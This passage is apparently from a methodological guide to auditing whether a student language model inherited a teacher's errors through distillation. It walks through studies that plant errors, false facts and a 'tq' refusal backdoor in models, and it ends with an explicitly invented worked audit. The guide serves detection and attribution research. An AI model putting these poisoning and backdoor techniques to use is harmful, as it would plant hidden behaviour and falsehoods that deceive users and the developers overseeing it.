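In all 30 pairs, the student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the same student did without a teacher. In the published counts, repeated mistakes rose from 276 to 302 on average, with individual rises of between 6 and 67. The strongest teacher made roughly 310 false positives. One student repeated 211 of them without seeing that teacher's predictions and 235 after learning from those predictions, so most of the overlap occurred without any teaching, and inheritance added 24 mistakes.

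Dividing by that student's own mistakes would make the effect look much larger. The student made 514 false positives without a teacher and 335 with one, and the share that the teacher also made rose from 41 to 70 percent. This share rose mostly because the student made 203 fewer mistakes that the teacher didn't make. Investigators should therefore divide by the number of the teacher's mistakes, which is the same in every arm.

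The comparison with no teacher doesn't show whether students picked up their own teacher's mistakes or whether any teacher would have led them to make mistakes on the same difficult jets. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked at ordinary jets that one teacher accepted and another rejected. Students were more likely to accept such a jet if they had learned from the teacher that accepted it. This comparison of A with B is the study's best evidence of inheritance.

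The result doesn't carry over directly to language models that learn from text. These students learned from the teachers' probabilities, and each jet had only one possible wrong answer, so the study can't show whether a student would copy a rare wrong answer from text generated by a teacher.

### Planting errors in a teacher

A teacher model's natural errors have unknown origins, and some are common misconceptions. Investigators who plant an error in the teacher know where it came from and can check how often the student makes it before training.

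An investigator who plants errors can also choose them at random, which wasn't done in the counts of matching mistakes in the previous section. For example, the investigator can prepare 400 false answers, plant a random 200 in the teacher, and use the other 200 to measure how often the student would give such answers anyway. Because the choice is random, any difference between the two sets in how hard the questions are, or how widely the false answers are believed, is due to chance.

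In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to make a simple mistake. The task was to score eight items and return them as a list. About a fifth of the lists in the teachers' training data stopped after the seventh item. The teachers then ended the list early in 19 to 22 percent of their answers, while the students, from four model families, did so in at most 1 of 808 answers.

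The study used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities at each token. Its two common versions are named after the direction in which they measure the distance between the two models' probabilities.

At each position in the student's answer, forward-KL training draws a token from the teacher's probabilities and trains the student to predict it. After the seventh item, the teacher's token closes the list about one time in five. The student therefore gets many examples of the error, even if it would never close the list early on its own.

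Reverse-KL training uses only the tokens that the student wrote. It makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one. If the student closes the list early in one of 1,000 answers, training has only one example of that behavior to reinforce.

Let $q$ be the teacher's probability of making the error at this point and $p$ the student's. In a simplified calculation, the push towards the error is proportional to

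$$\text{forward: } q-p \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } p(1-p)\Big[\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\Big]$$

With $q$ at 0.2 and $p$ at 0.0007, the forward push is about 0.2 and the reverse push about 0.004, roughly 50 times weaker. Both reach zero when the student makes the error as often as the teacher, so they lead to the same error rate at different speeds. Li and colleagues found that the formula predicted which method would pass on the error but not how quickly.

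Within 42 training steps, forward-KL training raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points on average, while reverse-KL training raised it by less than 0.05 points. To test the explanation, the researchers made the reverse-KL training signal as strong as the forward-KL signal at the one decision where the list could end early. The students then learned the error in every run, on both pairs of models tested.

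Ordinary training on the teacher's written answers raised the error rate by 19 to 23 points. Developers who can buy only a model's text have to train this way, so the reverse-KL result gives little reason to expect their student models to avoid the teacher's errors.

### How an inherited error can go unnoticed

A short experiment can miss an error that a longer one would find. When Li and colleagues extended reverse-KL training from 42 to 210 steps, three of eight runs with one student model picked up the error, though none had by step 42. The error rates in those three runs first passed 10 percent at steps 126, 126 and 168, and ended at 17 to 20 percent, close to the teacher's 19.4 percent. The other five runs never rose above one error in 800 samples.

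A small difference in how often a student makes an error before training can decide whether it picks the error up. That student picked up the error within 42 steps if it started out making it in 0.11 percent of its answers, but not if it started at 0.05 percent. Telling these two rates apart takes thousands of samples. It is therefore hard to establish before training that a student never makes the error, since even one that errs once in 1,000 answers has a 45 percent chance of making no errors in 800.

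The decoding method also affects whether a test detects an inherited error. Many evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token. If a student closes the list early with probability 0.2, greedy decoding will always continue it. In the Qwen3 experiments, students' greedy answers looked nearly perfect, but their sampled answers contained the teacher's error at about the teacher's rate. Greedy answers did get worse in two other model families, so greedy decoding reveals some inherited errors and misses others. Sampling several answers to each question is safer.

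A student can also inherit a teacher's tendency to err without inheriting the exact wrong answer, so counting matching wrong answers can miss the inheritance. Li and colleagues trained one teacher to write a particular nonexistent product code, which it did in 18.5 percent of its answers. After forward-KL training, the student never wrote that code in 2,400 answers, but it wrote some other nonexistent code in the same place in 296 of them (12.3 percent).

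Something similar happened with SQL, a language for querying databases. A teacher added a fixed sentence after 14.4 percent of its queries. Its forward-KL student added extra text after 25.2 percent of its own, but never the teacher's sentence. The student's answers were also worse in other ways, so some of the extra text might reflect general damage. An investigator should therefore count both exact matches and errors of any kind where the error was planted, and compare both counts with those for a student of a clean teacher.

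In one such comparison from the study, a student that often ran past the end of the list learned separately from a clean teacher and from one with the planted error. Both teachers corrected the overrun equally well, but only the student of the teacher with the planted error began to close the list early, in 9 percent of its answers. Without the clean teacher, the early closing could have looked like an overcorrection.

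### Planting false facts in training text

Investigators are more likely to be interested in false facts than in list lengths. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on text that gave false capitals for certain countries, such as Berlin for France. They trained matched copies on the same text with the true capitals in the same places. Another copy, trained on the true text with a different random seed, showed how much two models trained on the true text differ by chance.

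After training on 1,000 false statements about each chosen country, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 percent of direct tests. The effect was much smaller in a game where the models answered yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight capitals. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training.

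The direct test could also miss a change. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But in those 15 cases, the result switched from the true capital to the planted one in 26 games, compared with an average of 3 between the two truthfully trained copies. An experiment with one question format can therefore overstate how widely a student uses a planted fact, or miss that the student has begun to learn it.

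A second experiment used real misinformation. Facebook posts had claimed that police arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had said that 183 people faced legal action, of whom 24 were charged over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the misleading posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text of the same length. The models then wrote summaries and briefings about the fires. Models trained on the misleading posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for those trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on the neutral text.

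Some models still repeated the story of arson arrests after they stopped giving the number 183. As with the product code, a search for the exact planted detail would have missed part of what they learned.

In both experiments, the models learned the falsehoods from documents that the researchers supplied, with no teacher model involved. The experiments show that false text can change a model's beliefs, and they show how to build matched controls, but they don't measure how many of a teacher's false beliefs a student learns from the teacher's ordinary writing. No published experiment seems to have planted a large set of false facts in one language model and counted how many another model learned from its text.

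Experiments that plant a falsehood also use far more false text than a student would normally see. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) usually trained on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens on one subject. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) estimated that 9 to 15 percent of its synthetic documents contained factual errors, compared with 1.8 percent of real ones, but these naturally occurring errors concerned many different facts. A realistic experiment would repeat each planted error only a few times and mix it with a lot of ordinary text.

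Even the format of the training text can change the result. *Believe It or Not* (2025) planted false facts using either documents or invented conversations between a user and an assistant. Conversations worked as well as documents when the model trained on both sides, but less well when it trained only on the assistant's replies, the standard practice.

### What passes through correct answers

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used a teacher swap to test whether keeping only a teacher's correct answers prevents inheritance. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when pursuing a goal, and another copy to avoid it. Both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept only the questions that both copies, and two further versions of the teacher, could answer correctly, and trained students on the correct answers.

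The students still differed in the same direction as their teachers. In test scenarios about harm, a Qwen2.5-7B student of the cautious teacher avoided the harmful option 58.7 percent of the time, compared with 31.0 percent for a student of the other teacher. For Granite students, the figures were 51.5 and 28.1 percent. These students had different starting weights from their teachers, whereas earlier work on subliminal learning, the transfer of traits through unrelated data, mostly used teachers and students with the same starting weights.

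Part of the effect came from a few ordinary-looking words. At about 2 percent of positions, the teacher that wrote the answer would have chosen the word that appeared, but the other teacher would have chosen a different one. Ignoring these positions during training reduced the gap between the Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 points, and between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Ignoring the same number of random positions barely changed the gap or slightly widened it.

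The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher, and Granite students barely differed. The study also concerns a general attitude to risk, which is much less specific than a wrong date. The result shows that filtering out wrong answers can leave some of a teacher's influence in place, but it is weak evidence that a student could learn a false date from correct answers about chemistry.

A backdoor is closer to a specific error, because it appears only after a particular trigger. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request containing the letters "tq". Each student then trained on its teacher's answers to 3,000 requests, 150 of which had the trigger. Other students trained on the same requests without a teacher, using human answers to the ordinary requests and the same fixed refusal for each request with the trigger.

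The researchers measured how much more often a student refused after "tq" than after six similar pairs of letters. The table shows the difference when the trigger came at the end of the request:

| Student family | With a teacher | Without a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma | 0.805 | 0.771 |
| Qwen | 0.513 | 0.013 |

The Llama and Gemma students learned nearly all of the behaviour from the 150 examples alone. Someone who compared only the teachers and their students would have wrongly attributed it to the teachers.

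The Qwen student did need a teacher, but the teacher may only have helped it learn an error that someone else put into the data. A third kind of student, trained on the teacher's text without its probabilities, reached 0.398. Its training text had the same refusals after the trigger as the no-teacher student's and differed only in the other 2,850 answers, which were harmless. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student learns a teacher's text more easily than human writing, which may leave it more capacity for the few unusual examples.

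When none of the 3,000 requests had the trigger, the students picked up hardly any of the backdoor. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found a similar contrast. Students picked up behaviour linked to benchmarks even from the teacher's number sequences, but little of a hidden refusal trigger. A wrong date is probably more like the trigger than like a broad attitude, so a student is unlikely to learn it from text about other subjects. Before concluding that a planted fact didn't transfer, an investigator should check that the teacher's text contained it.

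### Correcting the teacher's answers

The corrected arm tests the remedy a developer would most like to use. If the teacher's wrong statements caused the student's errors, correcting those statements should reduce the errors.

The investigator should change the training data as little as possible. Deleting a wrong answer also removes a training example, and having another model rewrite it introduces a second teacher. When Tang and Yen had other models paraphrase their teachers' answers, the gap between the two teachers' students remained, but the paraphrasing also affected the students. When a Qwen student trained on answers from the unmodified teacher, its rate of avoiding harm fell by 14.5 points if Ministral had paraphrased them and rose by 18.6 points if Granite had.

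A better correction replaces the false date, name or number and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. In longer answers, the investigator also has to correct any reasoning that depends on the false detail. It helps to make the same number of harmless edits in a separate copy of A's answers, such as replacing one true detail with another. If the students' errors fall only after the real corrections, editing alone didn't cause the fall.

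Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether the correction worked. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model solve 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each and divided the solutions into 22,222 correct and 25,778 wrong ones. Students trained only on wrong solutions reached 97.7 percent of the accuracy of those trained only on correct ones. They also improved on the training problems. One 4-billion-parameter student went from about 13 to 35 percent correct on problems for which it had seen only wrong solutions.

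The likely explanation is that the students mostly learned how to work through a problem step by step. A correction could therefore remove many specific errors with almost no change in accuracy. The study didn't report how often the students repeated the particular wrong answers that appeared in their training text, which an investigator would need to know.

How closely the student imitates the teacher is no better a measure. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analysed a mathematical model in which the teacher misses part of the truth. They proved that the student's training and its distance from the teacher stay the same however much the teacher misses, so only a comparison with the truth reveals the errors. The investigator therefore has to count A's listed errors one by one in each arm.

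### How many training runs are enough

Suppose an investigator plants 200 errors in teacher A and none in teacher B. Students of B give 2 percent of the planted answers, or 4, and students of A give 10 percent, or 20. If each of the 200 questions were an independent observation, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02\times0.98}{200}+\frac{0.10\times0.90}{200}}\approx 0.023$$

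The difference of 8 points would be about 3.4 standard errors, which looks convincing after training just one student on each teacher.

But the 200 answers come from a single training run and share its accidents. Two runs with the same data can differ because of the order of the examples or other random choices. Suppose the true rate of adoption varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points for A's students and 1 point for B's. The standard error then depends mainly on the number of runs:

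| Runs in each arm | Planted errors | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 5.6 points |
| 1 | 2,000 | 5.2 points |
| 6 | 200 | 2.3 points |
| 6 | 2,000 | 2.1 points |

With one run in each arm, the 8-point difference is only 1.4 standard errors. Using ten times as many questions would hardly help, but six runs in each arm would give about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

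Six is only a guide because it is based on an assumed amount of variation between runs. A few pilot runs can estimate the actual amount, which can be large. In ErrOPD, the eight longer reverse-KL runs had an average error rate of about 7 percent, but no run ended near that figure. If three in eight runs pick up an error, an experiment with three runs will miss it about a quarter of the time.

Asking one student the same question many times doesn't show how much students differ from each other. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) found that standard distillation makes each student's own answers less variable but leaves large differences between students. A single student can therefore give very consistent answers that another student wouldn't give.

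The number of questions does matter for a claim about a single student. If the investigator chose the 200 planted errors at random from 400, a large difference between the planted and unplanted errors in that student is good evidence that it learned from the planted ones, but doesn't show how often other students would. Similarly, Sumit and colleagues note that their confidence intervals, which come from resampling the test questions, apply only to the models they trained. They report variation between training runs separately.

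A claim about teachers in general requires several teachers. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) counts runs of the same configuration as repeated measurements, not separate cases, when it tests whether a result holds across configurations. This choice matters a lot in the jet-tagging study, whose 30 pairs share six teachers, five students and one set of test jets. If the pairs were independent, 30 rises out of 30 would happen by chance about once in a billion experiments. Counting only the teachers gives six out of six, which would happen by chance once in 64.

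### Applying small experiments to large models

Most of the students in these experiments were small. The jet taggers had about 200,000 parameters, the backdoor students about 0.5 to 1 billion, and the students in ErrOPD and *Imprinting* up to about 8 billion. Leading models are much larger and train on far more text.

A student model can be too small to inherit anything from its teacher. In the jet-tagging study, a student with about 1,000 parameters did not move closer to its teacher after distillation and did not benefit from the process. A failure to copy at that size is weak evidence about larger students.

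Training on false facts might affect larger models less because they have learned the true ones more firmly, but the evidence is mixed. In Tian and Rizoiu's game, training on false capitals raised false choices by 14.4 points in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 3.1 points in one with 3 billion. In a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, the increase was 10.3 points. Model family and earlier training seem to matter as well as size, so extrapolating from a few small models to a large one would be unreliable.

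Training length also differs. The 42 steps in ErrOPD covered 5,376 student answers. In a separate mathematics experiment with about 57 times that budget, students under reverse-KL training adopted phrases from their teacher that they had not used before. A developer's full training run may pass on habits that do not appear in a short experiment. It may also dilute them, since the teacher's text could be a small part of the data.

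Small experiments are most useful for finding out whether a kind of error *can* pass from a teacher to a student, and which training methods make that more likely. They can't measure how many errors a particular large model inherited. To get closer to that number, an investigator can train the suspected student's own reference checkpoint on varying amounts of the suspected text. If the budget only covers smaller models, it makes sense to use several sizes from the same family, because an effect that stays about the same across sizes is a better guide to the large model than a bigger effect in only one.

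## Put the checks together in a worked audit

The following audit and its numbers are invented. A company suspects that a rival trained its model, B, on the output of the company's model, A. The company hires an investigator to find out whether B inherited any of A's mistakes. Because the company named the pair in advance, the investigator doesn't have to correct for searching through many pairs.

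Both models answer 4,000 short-answer questions. The investigator uses a new random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices) for each question. Ali found that one model's errors showed a detectable pattern across questions when all the questions shared a seed or the same worked examples, but not when the model drew each answer independently.

A errs on 600 of the 4,000 questions and B on 800. If their errors were independent, we would expect 0.15 × 0.20 × 4,000 = 120 shared failures. They actually share 360, and give the same wrong answer on 210 of these. The formula that Gorbett and colleagues use gives an error correlation of 0.42, half the maximum possible at these error rates.

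### From 210 matches to 35

The investigator applies the checks to all 600 of A's wrong answers, not only the 210 that B shares. This keeps the reviewers from treating the shared answers differently, and the investigator can reuse the same list to compare A with other models.

Experts first review the questions without seeing the models' answers. They find a wrong key or ambiguous wording in 120 of the 600 questions A got wrong, including 70 of the matches. In total, the review removes 150 questions and lowers the number of shared failures from 360 to 250. On the remaining 3,850 questions, accuracy alone predicts 84 shared failures, and also accounting for question difficulty raises this to 170. The models still fail together on 80 more questions than expected, so the investigator next examines the models' answers.

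Twelve unrelated models, called the filter models, now answer the same questions. The investigator classes a wrong answer from A as popular if at least three filter models also give it. Excluding the popular answers removes 180 of A's wrong answers and 80 of the matches.

Popular wrong answers can be even more common on multiple-choice tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Questions that only a few models missed may have inflated that figure, but a filter like this one would probably still remove most matches on such a test.

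Surveys and text from before late 2022 show that another 50 of A's answers are popular falsehoods, including 25 of the matches. That leaves 35:

| A's wrong answers | Number | B gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key or ambiguous question | 120 | 70 |
| Often given by unrelated models | 180 | 80 |
| Popular falsehoods | 50 | 25 |
| Remaining | 250 | 35 |
| Total | 600 | 210 |

### Why filtering and comparison need different models

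To find out whether 35 is a lot, the investigator takes eight more unrelated models, none of them a filter model, and counts how many of A's 250 remaining answers each one also gives.

Reusing the filter models as comparison models would make B look suspicious even if it had learned nothing from A. Suppose every unrelated model gives a certain wrong answer 10 percent of the time. If A and B match on that answer, the filter removes the match only if at least three of the twelve filter models also give it, which has an 11 percent chance of happening. If A matches one of the filter models instead, that model already counts as one of the three, so only two of the other eleven need to agree, and the chance of removal rises to 30 percent. The filter would therefore remove a much larger share of the comparison models' matches than of B's.

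*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this error circular analysis, or double dipping, which means using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. Reusing data isn't always wrong. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* discusses a narrower rule, under which reuse invalidates a test if the result depends on the selection even when there is no real effect. That condition holds here because a filter model's answers help decide which of its own matches are kept.

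B and its reference checkpoint also can't be filter models. If B were one, the filter would be more likely to remove B's matches.

### Comparing and retraining

The eight comparison models match 6 to 14 of A's 250 remaining wrong answers, with an average of 10, while B matches 35. If B were unrelated to A, it would still have a 1 in 9 chance of having the most matches. The size of the gap is stronger evidence, because B's count is about 3.2 standard errors above the closest model's 14, which is still significant after correcting for eight comparisons.

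B's reference checkpoint gives 12 of the answers, so B looked like an unrelated model before the suspected training. The released version gives 23 more. The comparison models came out at about the same time as B, and none gives more than 14 of the answers, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the rise. But B's developer may have added other new data along with A's text.

To separate these causes, the investigator retrains the reference checkpoint separately on A's outputs, another teacher's outputs and human answers. All three sets use the same prompts, as in Tang and Yen's experiment, but here the investigator keeps A's mistakes. The prompts cover the same subjects as the test without repeating its questions, because B may never have seen A's answers to those questions.

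The table shows the average number of matches over six training runs of each kind, next to the results for B and its checkpoint:

| Model | Matches with A's 250 remaining answers |
|---|---|
| B | 35 |
| B's reference checkpoint | 12 |
| Checkpoint retrained on A's outputs | 31 |
| Checkpoint retrained on another teacher's outputs | 11 |
| Checkpoint retrained on human answers | 10 |

Training on A's outputs produces 20 more matches than training on the other teacher's outputs and 21 more than training on the human answers. B has 23 more matches than its checkpoint. A's data therefore accounts for an estimated 20 to 23 of the original 210 matches, or roughly a tenth.

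The estimate of 23 comes from B itself but includes the effect of anything else that changed between versions. The retraining estimate isolates the effect of A's outputs but comes from copies of the checkpoint instead of B. Because the two estimates have different weaknesses, their close agreement makes both more credible.

If the 250 answers were independent, the rise of 23 would have a margin of error of about 13 either way. The investigator should report that margin as well as the range of 20 to 23, which is not a confidence interval.

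### Which matches came from A

The retraining shows how many matches came from A's data, but not which ones. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, study the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without its suspected cause. In a randomised experiment, this probability is at least

$$1-\frac{1}{RR}$$

where $RR$ is the rate of the outcome with the cause divided by the rate without it. The investigator decided which data each copy would train on, so the retraining can serve as such an experiment. The results give a minimum of 1 − 11/31, or 65 percent, against the other teacher and 1 − 10/31, or 68 percent, against human answers.

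This is a minimum because A's outputs could also have prevented some matches. If they prevented 3 of the 11 matches that would have occurred with the other teacher and added 23 new ones, the total would still be 31, but 74 percent of the matches would be due to A. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) shows that the formula is exact only if the cause never prevents the outcome.

Some courts use the same reasoning. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2004 US case about breast implants in which the court required evidence that the implants at least doubled the risk of disease. Doubling the risk makes it more likely than not that the exposure caused a given person's disease. A's outputs nearly tripled the number of matches, so a randomly chosen match from the retrained models is probably due to those outputs.

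Repeated training runs can provide more evidence about a particular answer. Suppose that copies trained on A's outputs give A's wrong date for a treaty in five of six runs, while copies trained on other data give it in one of twelve. The formula gives a minimum of 90 percent for that date. Eighteen runs give only rough estimates of these rates, so it is better to call the date a strong candidate for an inherited error than a proven one.

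### Why the estimate is probably too low

The filters removed 105 matches because unrelated models or people often give the same answers, but B may have learned some of these from A. If B's reference checkpoint had given only 90 of these 105 answers, the filters would have hidden a rise of 15. The investigator can look for such a rise by repeating the counts with these answers included. The result would be less certain, because B could have learned these answers from many other sources.

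Some of the filter models may also have learned from A without the investigator's knowledge. If three of the twelve inherited the same error, the filter would class it as popular and remove it. If some of the comparison models had also learned from A without the investigator knowing, B's excess would look smaller.

Counting only exact matches also misses cases where B learned from A to invent an answer but invented a different one.

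### Combining the checks without counting evidence twice

The checks are not independent, so multiplying their results would overstate the evidence. Suppose the investigator judges B's excess over unrelated models to be 50 times as probable under inheritance as without it, and judges the rise from the checkpoint to be 50 times as probable too. Multiplying the two would give a likelihood ratio of 2,500, even though both results depend on the same 35 matches and an unusual source that B's developer added in the last version could explain both.

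Forensic scientists face the same problem. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, warns that treating related observations as independent risks double-counting. On its scale, a ratio of 50 means that the observations are "more probable" under one explanation than the other, and 2,500 means "very much more probable". An investigator who counted the same evidence twice, multiplying 50 by 50, would move up two levels on the scale.

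It is better to combine the checks in sequence. The review and the filters determine which answers to count, the comparison models and the checkpoint provide an estimate of how many matches to expect, and the retraining tests whether A's outputs can produce matches beyond that number. The retraining adds new data but uses the same questions and checkpoint, so it isn't fully independent either.

### Two results that would change the verdict

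Suppose that B's reference checkpoint had already given 33 of the 250 answers. B would still match A far more often than unrelated models do, but the suspected data could explain only about 2 of those matches, and a rise that small could easily be chance. The checkpoint might have trained on A's text earlier, A might have learned from one of B's predecessors, or both might have learned from a third model. The verdict would be excess agreement of unknown origin. The next step would be to find a checkpoint from before A's release, which couldn't have learned from A.

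Now suppose the checkpoint had given 12 answers, as in the original case, but each of the three kinds of retraining had left about 11. B's rise from 12 to 35 would still need an explanation, and the investigator would have no experimental evidence that A's outputs caused it. Other new data might be responsible, or the experiment might have been too short or used the wrong sample of A's text.

Li and colleagues found that reverse-KL training can take a long time to pass on a rare error. A null result after reverse-KL training is therefore weaker evidence against inheritance than a null result after ordinary training on A's written answers.

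Planted errors can show whether the experiment was able to detect inherited errors. The investigator adds 50 invented errors to a copy of A's outputs, at about the same frequency as A's own errors, and retrains the checkpoint on that copy. If the retrained model learns many of the planted errors but none of A's own, A's outputs become a less likely cause. If it learns neither kind, the experiment was too weak to settle the question.

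### Four strengths of claim

The investigator's report should say no more than the evidence supports. This table gives wording for four strengths of claim in the original case, with what to publish alongside each:

| Claim | Wording | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement observed | "The answer key marked both models wrong on 360 of 4,000 questions. They gave the same answer on 210 of these." | Questions, answer key, model versions, prompts, seeds, all answers, the rule for deciding that two answers match, and how the investigator chose the pair |
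| Excess agreement after stated adjustments | "After the removal of faulty questions, popular answers and popular falsehoods, B gave 35 of A's 250 remaining wrong answers. Eight unrelated models gave 6 to 14." | Reviewers' decisions, the names and known ancestry of filter and comparison models, filter thresholds, each model's count, and results with and without each filter |
| Evidence of a training link | "B gave 23 more of A's wrong answers than its reference checkpoint did. This rise is more probable if B trained on A's text than if it did not." | The checkpoint's date and origin, other changes between versions, other possible teachers, the basis for any likelihood ratio, and any documents or account records |
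| Demonstrated effect of the teacher's data on these errors | "Retraining B's checkpoint on A's outputs produced about 20 more matches than retraining it on other data. The effect on B itself is probably similar." | Training data and settings for every arm, each run's results, answers to each question, margins of error, and any tests with planted errors |

Under the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance on separating facts from opinions, "I found none of the material" is a fact, while "none of the material was present" may not be. The first claim is similarly worded to describe only what the key marked wrong, because some of the 210 answers are actually right.

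The second claim leaves open how the models came to agree. Kim and colleagues claim about this much when they report that models from the same company agree more often on wrong answers. Phrases such as "consistent with copying" are stronger than they seem, because the matches may be just as consistent with a shared human source. For this reason, the guidance advises expert witnesses not to use "consistent with" when the defence has offered no explanation of its own.

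For the third claim, the guidance recommends comparing how probable the evidence is under two competing explanations. It also warns against the prosecutor's fallacy, which here would mean concluding that the odds are 50 to 1 that B trained on A's text because the rise is 50 times as probable if it did. On the guidance's scale, "more probable" means a ratio between 10 and 100, so an investigator who can't support a ratio of at least 10 should use weaker wording.

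Evidence of a training link can also come from outside the shared mistakes. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for what developers disclose about training data, so B's public summary is worth checking. Account records can be much more direct. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026), OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation in September 2026. Even if such accusations of a training link are true, they don't show that a student inherited any particular mistake.

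The investigator could also use the method of Rawat and colleagues to score A's text against that of other candidate teachers. They report distillation only if the same teacher scores highest on two separate sets of prompts, by a large enough margin on each. This rule missed one of seven models known to have trained on DeepSeek-R1's text, because the top teacher's margin was too small on one set. A threshold chosen using their laboratory models was right in 85.5 percent of laboratory cases but only 53.6 percent of cases with real models.

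Any test for a link needs control students that learned from a different source. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) hid a statistical pattern, or watermark, in a teacher's text and looked for it in students' text. Its test detected the watermark in about 80 percent of texts from students of watermarked teachers, but also flagged 1.3 to 1.4 percent of texts from students of unmarked teachers, slightly above the intended 1 percent. The paper recommends including these control students when setting the threshold.

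The fourth claim needs evidence of a training link as well as the retraining experiment. Without that link, the experiment shows only that A's outputs could have caused the errors. The claim also covers only these errors, not B's overall quality. In the jet-tagging experiments, Agarwal and colleagues found that distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. B may likewise have inherited about 20 of A's mistakes and still become more accurate by training on A's text.
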